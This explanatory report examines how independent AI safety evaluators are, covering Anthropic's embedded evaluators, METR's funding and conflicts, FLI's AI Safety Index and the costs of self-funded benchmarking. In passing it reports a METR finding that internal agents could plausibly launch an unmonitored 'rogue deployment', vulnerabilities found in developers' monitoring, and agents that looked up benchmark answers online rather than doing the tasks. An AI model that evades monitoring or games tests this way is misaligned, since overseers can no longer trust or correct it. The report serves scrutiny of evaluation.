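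The arrangement probably meets the condition on contingent payment, since there is no sign that Accenture earns more for favorable findings. A fixed fee is enough to meet this condition, even though Anthropic could still decline to renew the contract after a harsh report. The condition is therefore the easiest of the three to meet and the least informative.

The evaluators who drafted the conditions have an interest in the outcome, because a rule that excludes consultants with other business would leave more of the field to nonprofits. However, financial auditors already face restrictions on selling other services to the companies they audit, and the evidence for those restrictions does not depend on who signed the letter.

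Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Pooled funding means several payers contribute to a fund that none of the assessed companies controls. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had already proposed this in June. Anthropic also said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

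Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, because no common fund exists. But Accenture has a lot of other business at stake, and Anthropic could have paid a firm that had none. Perhaps no such firm could supply enough qualified people. The deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators with fewer ties, and Accenture can work for other developers. But if those developers are also Accenture's business partners, working for them would not make it much more independent.

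METR also negotiated with Anthropic in September and planned to pay for its part of the work itself. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. One person said that Anthropic had softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October.

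Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe "all of" its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI's denial covered only approval over the full text, so it may still have wanted broad powers to redact. The anonymous sources may have had their own reasons to pressure the companies during a negotiation, but neither reply directly contradicts their account.

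Both companies have a real commercial interest to protect. They may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and an evaluator who has worked inside one could take its methods to a rival. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators pose a greater risk to intellectual property than remote ones, partly because they come across sensitive information by accident. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. In the invented monitoring example, a developer could argue that the 80 percent coverage figure would help an attacker, but readers need to know that a fifth of sessions are not monitored to judge whether the monitoring is adequate.

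One solution is to let the developer redact the number but not the evaluator's opinion of it. The evaluator could then report that the coverage was too low, that the developer had redacted the exact figure and that, in the evaluator's view, the redaction was unjustified. Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar. They would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluator, who should say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

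Some of the proposed protections for secrets could weaken the evaluations. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams as they work. An engineer who knows about a problem is less likely to mention it when a manager is in the room. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which conflicts with constant observation.

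The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A bar on individuals would let an evaluation organisation serve several developers with separate teams, while a bar on the whole organisation would make it dependent on a single client.

Rumman Chowdhury, now chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. She competes with evaluators for some of the same work, but METR and Redwood had already described such a trade-off in their own report on OpenAI.

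### METR's terms from October

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with employee-like access. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

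Anthropic also described a system with three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
| Third | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

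SecureBio is in the first tier, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the third. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in the contract, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

These terms are much stronger than those of the March pilot, and they provide much of what Amodei promised, at least for one evaluator. If METR publishes a report objecting to a redaction and still keeps its access, that will give outsiders better evidence of its independence than any contract can.

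Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. The exception for privileged information could matter most after an accident. Evaluators would most want to read the documents from the company's internal investigation, but companies often have lawyers direct these investigations, which can make the documents privileged. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when there is a good reason.

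The team also works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means that the six team members cannot ask a sceptical colleague outside the team whether they have become too trusting. Sharing an office for months with the people they assess makes that a risk.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the scale. He argues that large banks get rotating teams of examiners, while six people could spend most of their time just keeping up with a company's internal documents. Krell sells security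 services and has no inside knowledge of METR's work, but the investigators at OpenAI had the same problem when they ran out of people to read the transcripts.

The difference in numbers is easier to fix than the difference in authority. Bank examiners are there by law, and a bank cannot ask the government to send someone else, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

### When access depends on consent

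Supporters of embedded evaluation have strong evidence that it finds problems. The March pilot uncovered flaws that no outside test could have reached, and the investigators at OpenAI spotted missing data because they could ask follow-up questions. Charnock and colleagues add that embedding can be safer for the developer, since evaluators can examine sensitive systems on site without taking copies. They want continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a right to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board.

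Critics reply that an evaluator who can lose this access has a reason to protect it. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding makes evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal, and they think it encourages a narrow idea of what evaluation is for. For example, a hospital manager who wants a chatbot for discharge letters would learn little from a report on how Anthropic monitors its programming agents. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to a particular system in a particular use, and that evaluators should retest the system when either changes.

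Both sides can be right, because access improves the evidence an evaluator collects, while dependence affects what it may be willing to write. A critical finding from an embedded evaluator deserves more weight than the same finding from an outsider, who has seen less and risks less by publishing it. A reassuring finding from an embedded evaluator deserves more weight only if the evaluator could have published the opposite and kept its position.

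A contract could make that easier to believe if it ran for a fixed term, required the developer to give public reasons for ending it early, and guaranteed the evaluator a final report if it had to leave. A developer that dismissed a critic would then at least draw attention to the criticism, though it could still decline to invite the critic back when the term ended.

Only a law can do that, and the new American laws do part of it. In September 2026 California created a system for officially recognising independent evaluators, but it does not require developers to use one. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to have an outside audit, but each will still hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old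 system.

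## Donor-funded evaluators: gifts, free access and social ties

METR has closer access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator, but donors fund it and Anthropic pays it nothing. This removes the most obvious reason for an evaluator to please a developer. In September 2026 several critics argued that donor funding reintroduces the conflict of interest, because some of the money for AI safety work comes from people who invested in Anthropic.

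### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI systems. It also says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of leading developers make or direct. METR's rule on employee donations used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees within limits. For example, senior decision-makers could not give, and employee gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding. The current rule does not exclude donations from people who have invested in the companies.

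Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite view of fees. Its *Our norms* argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and, apart from fees, accepts no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates.

METR does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens", the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges objects that tokens are these developers' main product, so refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions is not independence, though he is sure that METR would never resell them.

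His objection is stronger for the free tokens METR uses in its research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to buy. Free tokens for testing a developer's own model are more like a factory letting an inspector in. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. METR's funding page doesn't give the value of the tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much METR depends on them.

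Early access used to come with tighter restrictions. METR has written that its first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude were done under non-disclosure agreements, which gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. It asked people not to regard those pilots as audits.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR received about $17 million of a $38 million award for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and earns a small part of its income from a contract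 with the European AI Office.

METR announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026, more than four times the Audacious grant. The commitments may cover several years, so the total doesn't show METR's annual budget. The public list of donors gives no amounts and ends with "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, for information that includes funding and relations with developers. Some funding information may therefore not be public.

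### METR's test for conflicts of interest

METR's policy contains a test for deciding whether a conflict matters. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the main passage. Together with the commitments on METR's website, it gives the following procedure:

1. Write down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on a risk assessment.
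2. Write down how those people contributed.
3. Imagine publishing all of it. Would "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" have "materially less trust in the assessment"?
4. Mitigate the conflict where possible, and disclose in the report whatever remains.

The second step matters because the same tie can be harmless or serious, depending on the person's role. A former employee of the developer may have formatted the charts or written the conclusion. The word "materially" also lets METR ignore trivial ties, such as having met an Anthropic engineer at a conference.

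The test relies on METR's own staff to guess what an outsider would think, and people who have spent years in a small field may no longer notice what looks odd from outside it. The passage also covers only the staff who work on an assessment, so an evaluator could apply the test perfectly and never consider who funds the organisation.

### Shared offices and a job offer

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure and credits METR for its candour, but thinks the disclosure understates the problem.

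Suppose a METR assessor shares an office kitchen with engineers from the company she is assessing. A reasonable outsider would probably lose little trust in her report that a model completed 40 of 100 published tasks, because someone else can rerun the tasks. He might lose more trust in her opinion that the company's internal monitoring is adequate, because that opinion depends on confidential evidence and her own judgement, and she regularly meets the people it concerns.

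METR could seat its assessors elsewhere or ask someone outside this circle to review their judgements. A disclosure would be more useful if METR named the companies whose staff share the building and said whether its assessors work there. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

A more serious tie appeared in METR's November 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's risk report. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. METR disclosed the talks. But the review also used a checklist from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that METR helped write. On employment, the checklist covers only whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, and METR answered no.

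Most outsiders would trust an assessment less if one of its evaluators hoped to be hired by the company, unless that person played a very small part. METR followed its own rule by disclosing the evaluator's job talks, but taking the evaluator off the assessment would have been better. Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating, and a prospective salary could easily count as a financial interest.

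Bak-Coleman's second example is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The checklist has no question about recent jobs, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, the subject of the larger dispute in September.

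### The foundation's shares in Anthropic

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Two days later the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending financially on Anthropic and called for a congressional investigation. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Infobae reported that David Sacks was making a similar complaint.

Critics argue that METR can't judge Anthropic impartially. They say that donors who support METR, or foundations connected with those donors, own shares in Anthropic, so METR gains when the company does well.

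The first premise is largely documented. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has confirmed it: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* uses Forbes reports to trace the stake. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes valued them at $500 million that November.

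The current value is less certain. Forbes later estimated that the donated holding was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. This figure is a maximum, but Bass (2026) gives it as a minimum. He also calls the rise from $500 million "explosive growth", but the real increase may be smaller because he is comparing an estimate with an upper limit.

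Bass says that the shares make up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. That is possible, but Bass has not established it. The foundation's latest tax filing shows assets of $10.1 billion and lists private investments only in general categories, without naming Anthropic. If the $10.1 billion excludes the stake, shares worth $7.7 billion would be 43 percent of the combined total. If it already includes them at some earlier value, the proportion would be higher.

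### From the foundation to METR

The second premise is weaker. Bass calls Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network that includes METR, but METR's public list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, a legally separate grant-making organisation that Good Ventures helped to found. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, responded to the criticism by saying that the shares did not go to his organisation. His reply corrects a detail but doesn't address the concern, because the foundation that holds the shares may still pay for the grants Coefficient Giving recommends.

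The documented links between Coefficient Giving and METR are indirect. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR separated from in 2023. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. He suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits he "can't prove" it. If the $71 million includes this grant, the grant accounts for about 14 percent of it.

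Gyges writes that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, and that Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. These professional ties show that the people involved know one another, but not that Coefficient Giving pays METR.

Coefficient Giving's funding is much easier to document for Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, which publishes the dates and amounts of its larger grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Critics who want to study how this donor affects an evaluator would have better evidence there than at METR.

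### From funding to influence

Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong about METR's income. The claim has to be that METR's staff expect to lose money if Anthropic does badly.

This incentive may be weak, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a damning METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 5 percent. A $7.7 billion stake would lose $385 million. If the foundation gives away 5 percent of its assets each year, its annual giving would fall by about $19 million. If 1 percent of that giving reaches METR through intermediaries, METR would lose about $190,000 a year, a small sum for an organisation that had just raised $71 million in commitments.

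Bass goes further, claiming that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did. Good Ventures, at least, would probably survive. Even if the $10.1 billion in its filing included the entire Anthropic stake at its highest estimated value, losing it would leave $2.4 billion.

A donor who disliked a report could do more harm by withdrawing a whole grant, and METR's staff might soften a report without being asked. METR and Redwood admitted to feeling such pressure over their access to OpenAI. But nobody has produced evidence that a donor objected to one of METR's findings or that METR changed a finding to please one. Infobae also found no proof that METR follows instructions from Anthropic. In its policy, METR says only that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", and sets no limit on what any donor may give.

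Moskovitz's reply addresses the suspicion that he wants to enrich himself, but the foundation still has an interest in the share price because more valuable shares would let it give more away. Under Coefficient Giving's rules, the remedy for a staff member's conflict of interest ranges from telling the people who approve the grant to withdrawing from the decision, depending on how strong the conflict is, whether other reviewers are available and how biased the process might be or appear. These rules apply to individuals, so they don't cover shares held by the foundation that funds the grants.

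Bak-Coleman argues more carefully than Bass. He says the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and he doesn't claim that donors dictate reports. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI developers, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the environmental inspectors. The comparison raises the question of whether METR's reasonable outsider would trust those inspectors.

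People would probably not put much trust in a study of oil pollution funded by a charity that holds oil shares, but this comparison assumes that the charity wants oil to look clean. If the charity had also spent years warning about oil spills, its motives would be harder to judge, as are those of the donors who fund AI safety. The drug trials that Cochrane reviewed don't settle how donor funding affects evaluators, since the manufacturers paid for those trials directly.

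However, Bak-Coleman is right about appearances, because an outsider who learned of the shares and the RAND grant could reasonably trust METR's judgements about Anthropic somewhat less. METR could address much of this concern by publishing how much each large donor gives and asking those donors to declare their holdings in AI companies.

### Which way the bias would run

An investor in Anthropic would normally want reports that reassure customers and regulators. A donor who fears losing control of AI may welcome alarming reports, because they support the donor's concerns and the case for more funding. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares and supports work on AI risk has both of these conflicting interests.

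Bass resolves the contradiction by arguing that alarm helps Anthropic. He says frightening stories make its models seem powerful and create support for regulation that the company can then shape. This could be true of some reports. But if reassuring reports help Anthropic's sales and alarming ones help its publicity, no METR report could count against the theory. The theory becomes testable if it predicts that METR will sound alarmed about AI in general but treat Anthropic more gently than its rivals.

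An ideological conflict can arise without payment or pressure. METR wants the world to avoid "catastrophic mistakes" and studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Donors who share that fear will choose such a group over one that studies billing errors in hospital software. The published research can then contain many studies of lost control and few of billing errors, even if nobody alters a finding. Many METR staff and donors may also share assumptions about what counts as a warning sign. METR could guard against this by writing down before a test what result it would find reassuring, and by having a sceptic of AI risk review the plan.

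### Findings that somebody did not want

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reached a conclusion the developers had reason to dislike. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The finding counts against the idea that METR wants to protect the companies, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards alarm, because donors who fear such events would expect this result.

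In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly varied whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI tools on tasks in their own projects. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. Companies that sell programming tools had reason to be disappointed, as did people who expect AI to speed up its own development soon, including many who worry about the consequences. METR warned that the result described only early-2025 tools in one setting.

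This result is better evidence of METR's honesty than the Frontier Risk Report because it suited neither investors nor alarmed donors. But METR didn't need any developer's permission to run the experiment, and random assignment left it less room for judgement than it has when assessing a company's safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show how METR behaves when its access is at stake.

A finding about Anthropic itself, made close to its planned share sale, would be a harder test. In October 2026, around the time Anthropic filed for the sale, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An evaluator worried about the share price would have had good reason to wait.

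METR's work on monitoring also allows a rough check for favouritism. After its March test at Anthropic, METR attacked OpenAI's monitoring in the same way, with a colleague from Redwood. METR's *Updates* reports "several novel vulnerabilities" at Anthropic and "a number of novel vulnerabilities" at OpenAI. An evaluator that favoured Anthropic might have described the two differently. But the systems differed, and a one-line summary can hide a large difference in severity.

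An example with invented numbers shows how much such cases should change a reader's mind. Suppose an unbiased evaluator would publish an unwelcome finding 90 percent of the time and a biased one 50 percent of the time. A reader who began undecided should be 64 percent confident that the evaluator is unbiased after one such publication, and 85 percent confident after three independent ones. Real cases are weaker evidence because outsiders see only what METR published. The record makes crude control by donors or developers unlikely, but it can't rule out a mild bias in tone or in the choice of questions.

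### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit founded in 2014, gives the developers themselves letter grades twice a year in its AI Safety Index. FLI also campaigns on AI. Its home page lists the index alongside projects such as "Protect What's Human", under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". Anyone who visits the site can therefore see FLI's ideological commitment, whereas a reader of METR's reports would have to look up who funds them.

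For the 7 July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (threats to humanity as a whole), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public data and information that the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a reprint of an AFP news agency story.

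Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral each got an F, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, an article in a Korean daily (Min, 2026). No company earned an A in any category, and FLI judged all nine to be failing on existential safety. It also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their "red lines", earlier promises to stop development if risks passed a certain level.

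FLI's views can affect the grades even if everyone reports the facts accurately. Suppose a company earns a B (3 points) in five categories and an F (0 points) in existential safety. If the categories count equally, its average is 2.5, between a C+ and a B−, but without existential safety it would be a B. Someone who considers human extinction a remote worry would drop that category or give it less weight. FLI would find a safety index without it absurd.

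This choice lowers all nine companies' grades, so it affects their ranking less than the grades themselves. A reader who doubts FLI's view of existential risk can reasonably discount Anthropic's C+ and still learn something from its ranking above Meta.

The lower half of the ranking needs more caution because four of the five lowest-ranked companies, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer FLI's survey. These companies may have poor safety practices, or they may have adequate ones that they haven't described. Failure to respond can't explain every low ranking, since the Chinese developer Z.ai also ranked near the bottom and AFP did not list it among the companies that didn't respond.

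Mistral also blamed its last place on FLI's framework, which it said doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. The objection is self-interested, but it has some basis. A developer can't switch off a model that is already on other people's computers, so a promise to withdraw a dangerous model means little in Mistral's case. Outsiders can also inspect the weights of a downloadable model, which they can't do with a closed one. But because a downloadable model can't be recalled, there is more reason to test it carefully before release, and a grader could fairly ask Mistral for evidence of that testing.

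FLI's graders could reward companies that talk about catastrophic risk in terms FLI recognises, even though FLI has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic and criticised the company for "questionable military engagements". Because much of the evidence is public, a panel with different views could grade the same documents with the company names removed. If that panel also put Anthropic first and Mistral last, readers could be more confident that the order doesn't depend on FLI's beliefs.

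## Research paid for by the researcher

A researcher who pays for her own tests doesn't depend on a client or donor for next year's money, and nobody has a contractual right to approve her report. In the incentive model described earlier, f, the yearly profit from a client, is zero, so she loses no future fees by publishing a harsh report.

The model also shows why readers shouldn't trust a researcher just because she pays for her own work. A large evaluator could lose other clients if someone catches it slanting a report, but an unknown researcher may have almost no reputation to lose, so R can also be close to zero.

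### What self-funding leaves in place

Many people who pay for their own tests have something to sell. Iterate.ai, for example, competes with some of the companies it scored in its benchmark, IBIB. If a consultant reports that most chatbots are unsafe, clients might pay her to fix the problem. The same is true of the security companies that publish rankings.

Researchers who pay for their own tests can still be rewarded with attention. Suppose a researcher spends her weekends on four small tests. In three of them the models behave as their developers claim, and in the fourth a model does something alarming. The fourth will get far more readers, so she has a reason to publish only that one. Every number she publishes is accurate, but nobody else knows about the other three tests. A developer that publishes only the best of five runs is also selecting its results, but in its model's favor.

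A researcher who pays for her own tests also depends on the developer's public interface. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe HAL, a project led from Princeton that runs AI agents through standard tests and records the costs. Like Brundage and colleagues, they found that providers sometimes swap models without notice. Some resellers also offer compressed versions of a model under its usual name. When OpenAI removed a setting from the interface to two of its models, several of the programs that ran HAL's agents broke.

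A colleague who checks the work is probably the hardest thing to replace. Princeton University's *HAL* has about 30 authors, and they still spent a significant amount on runs that were worthless because test data had leaked. They found the leak only by using a language model to search the logs. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, the automatic grader scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8 percent. *HAL* lists 95.5 percent for the same result after manual grading. Someone working alone could easily have published the lower figure.

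### A budget for a small benchmark

The model usage for a benchmark costs

items × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token,

with one price for the tokens that the tester sends (input) and a higher one for those that the model writes (output).

The table applies this to 100 items with five repeats each. In one version, the model gives a short answer, as in the test of 100 dangerous requests. In the other, an agent works through many steps with software tools and uses about 115,000 tokens per attempt, the average in HAL's runs. The split between input and output tokens is an assumption. Kapoor and colleagues recorded the prices in September 2025. A million tokens of input cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same amount of output cost $75 with Opus and $0.40 with Flash.

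| | Short answers | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per attempt | 500 | 110,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 attempts with Claude Opus 4.1 | $41 | $1,013 |
| 500 attempts with Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.23 | $6.50 |

Testing ten models at Opus's price would cost about $410 for the short answers and $10,000 for the agent tasks. If a second model at the same price graded the short answers, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 for each, it would add $22.50 per model tested, more than half the cost of the answers. IBIB's bill, about $22 for each of its eleven systems, is in the same range.

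Costs have to be recalculated for newer models. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching from Sol to Astra roughly doubles the cost of a test of the same length. The table also leaves out the researcher's time. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software for the task, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week.

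### What the large runs cost

HAL's team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service test, a success rate of 60 percent in a single run can fall to 25 percent if the agent has to succeed in all eight runs. HAL's team has stopped adding new models while it studies this problem.

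Hugging Face also mentions an "independent reproduction" by Ndzomga that cost $46,000 for 242 agent runs, or about $190 per run. HAL lists a Franck Ndzomga among its authors and describes him as an independent researcher. If he is the same person, the reproduction is a useful check on the original runs, but it was not done by an outsider.

In FrontierMath Erdős, each attempt at a problem stops after $300 or 72 hours, so repeating the published comparison of five models on 68 problems could cost up to $102,000. Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra many extra attempts, often with larger budgets. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all Astra's attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for its benchmark run. Astra solved two problems in the benchmark run and five across all its attempts.

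The costs were also hard to track. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attempts it stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and disqualified one solution because it had cost $405. The $20,000 figure is close to 68 × $300, so it seems to include only the intended budget. At Astra's own prices, the run must have cost more than $35,000. All these figures are based on standard prices, and Epoch may have paid a different amount.

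An expensive benchmark can also become less useful quickly. By 29 October 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in one release by OpenAI. Future models may learn those solutions in training, which would leave later testers with fewer problems for comparing them. Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing solved problems becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write ones that are hard enough.

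### What a small budget leaves out

At $2 per attempt, $1,000 buys 500 attempts. A researcher could give ten models 50 tasks each and run every task once, but she would learn little about how consistent each model is. She could instead give one model 100 tasks and run each five times, but then she would learn nothing about the other nine models.

Price also affects which models she tests. In the table, one agent attempt with Opus costs as much as about 155 with Gemini Flash. She will be tempted to test the cheap models thoroughly and the expensive ones barely, even though the expensive ones are often more capable and so may be more dangerous.

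According to Hugging Face, researchers have made older question-and-answer benchmarks 100 to 200 times cheaper while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but they have made agent benchmarks at most 2 to 3.5 times cheaper. Spending more doesn't guarantee a higher score. On a web-browsing test in HAL, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and scored 40 percent, while another cost $171 and scored 42 percent.

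A shortened test that preserves the ranking can still miss rare failures, which are often what safety testers are looking for. If a chatbot gives dangerous help on two of 1,000 requests, a random sample of 100 of those requests will miss both about 81 percent of the time.

A few tests cost more than almost any individual could afford. PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. OpenAI, which built it, also made a version that costs less than half as much because many groups could not afford the original. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark. He would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, competing with governments to get it.

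Checking other people's runs is much cheaper. HAL's team publishes the full record of every model call, encrypted to keep automated scrapers from collecting it, and provides a script to decrypt it. A self-funded researcher can then look for mistakes in tens of thousands of dollars' worth of runs without paying for them. When the team searched the logs, it found agents that had looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task.

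### Free credits

Developers can ease the shortage of money by offering free credits, and Adan and colleagues note that some do so for safety research. HAL received credits from OpenAI and Google to evaluate those companies' models, which made up five of the nine in the original study. Its other funders include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several Princeton programmes. Nothing suggests that the credits changed a score, and the grants let HAL also test models whose developers gave it nothing.

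A researcher with only her savings has no reserve to draw on if a developer withdraws its support. Suppose a full agent test costs $1,000 per model. She has $1,000, and one developer offers her $5,000 in credits for its models. She can test five models from that developer and one from a rival. The developer doesn't control her scores, but its models make up most of her results. If it withdraws the credits after a poor result, she can't afford to repeat the test on those five models.

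A researcher who accepts free credits is no longer fully self-funded. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access to private models voluntarily, and that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". A researcher who relies on free credits has a milder version of this problem, because she can go back to paying, though only for a smaller study.

### Terms of use and safe harbour

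Even a researcher who pays the full price has to accept the developer's terms of use. If the terms forbid requests for dangerous material or attempts to bypass safeguards, she can break them by running a safety test. A developer that receives 100 requests about pathogens from one account can't easily tell whether the user is testing the model or wants the answers.

An account suspension can distort a self-funded researcher's results as well as interrupt her testing. The most dangerous requests are the most likely to trigger a suspension, so she may be unable to finish the most important part of the test. If she uses the same account for her business, she has another reason to choose milder requests. A university might help its researchers with legal advice, but she would have to pay for her own.

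Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues among the calls for a safe harbour, in which developers promise in advance to protect people who test their models in good faith. To be useful, the promise has to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, since a developer can end the research by closing the researcher's account.

It is hard to decide who should qualify for an exemption. A developer can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals could make the same claim. But if the developer approves each applicant, it can turn away its critics, and researchers again need the developer's permission. An outside body could approve applicants instead, or the rules could protect any tester who meets certain conditions, such as keeping dangerous outputs private and staying away from other customers' data.

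A self-funded researcher also needs somewhere to report what she finds. Under a flaw-disclosure scheme, a tester reports a problem privately, the developer gets a fixed time to repair it, and the tester may then publish. If the developer could extend the deadline indefinitely, it could block publication, just like a client with the right to approve the report.

### A project that scored its own independence

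Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail, describes itself as self-funded. Wedd says in *Adrian Wedd, Principal Researcher* that he built it. Its published work includes a scale for measuring how independent AI safety organisations are.

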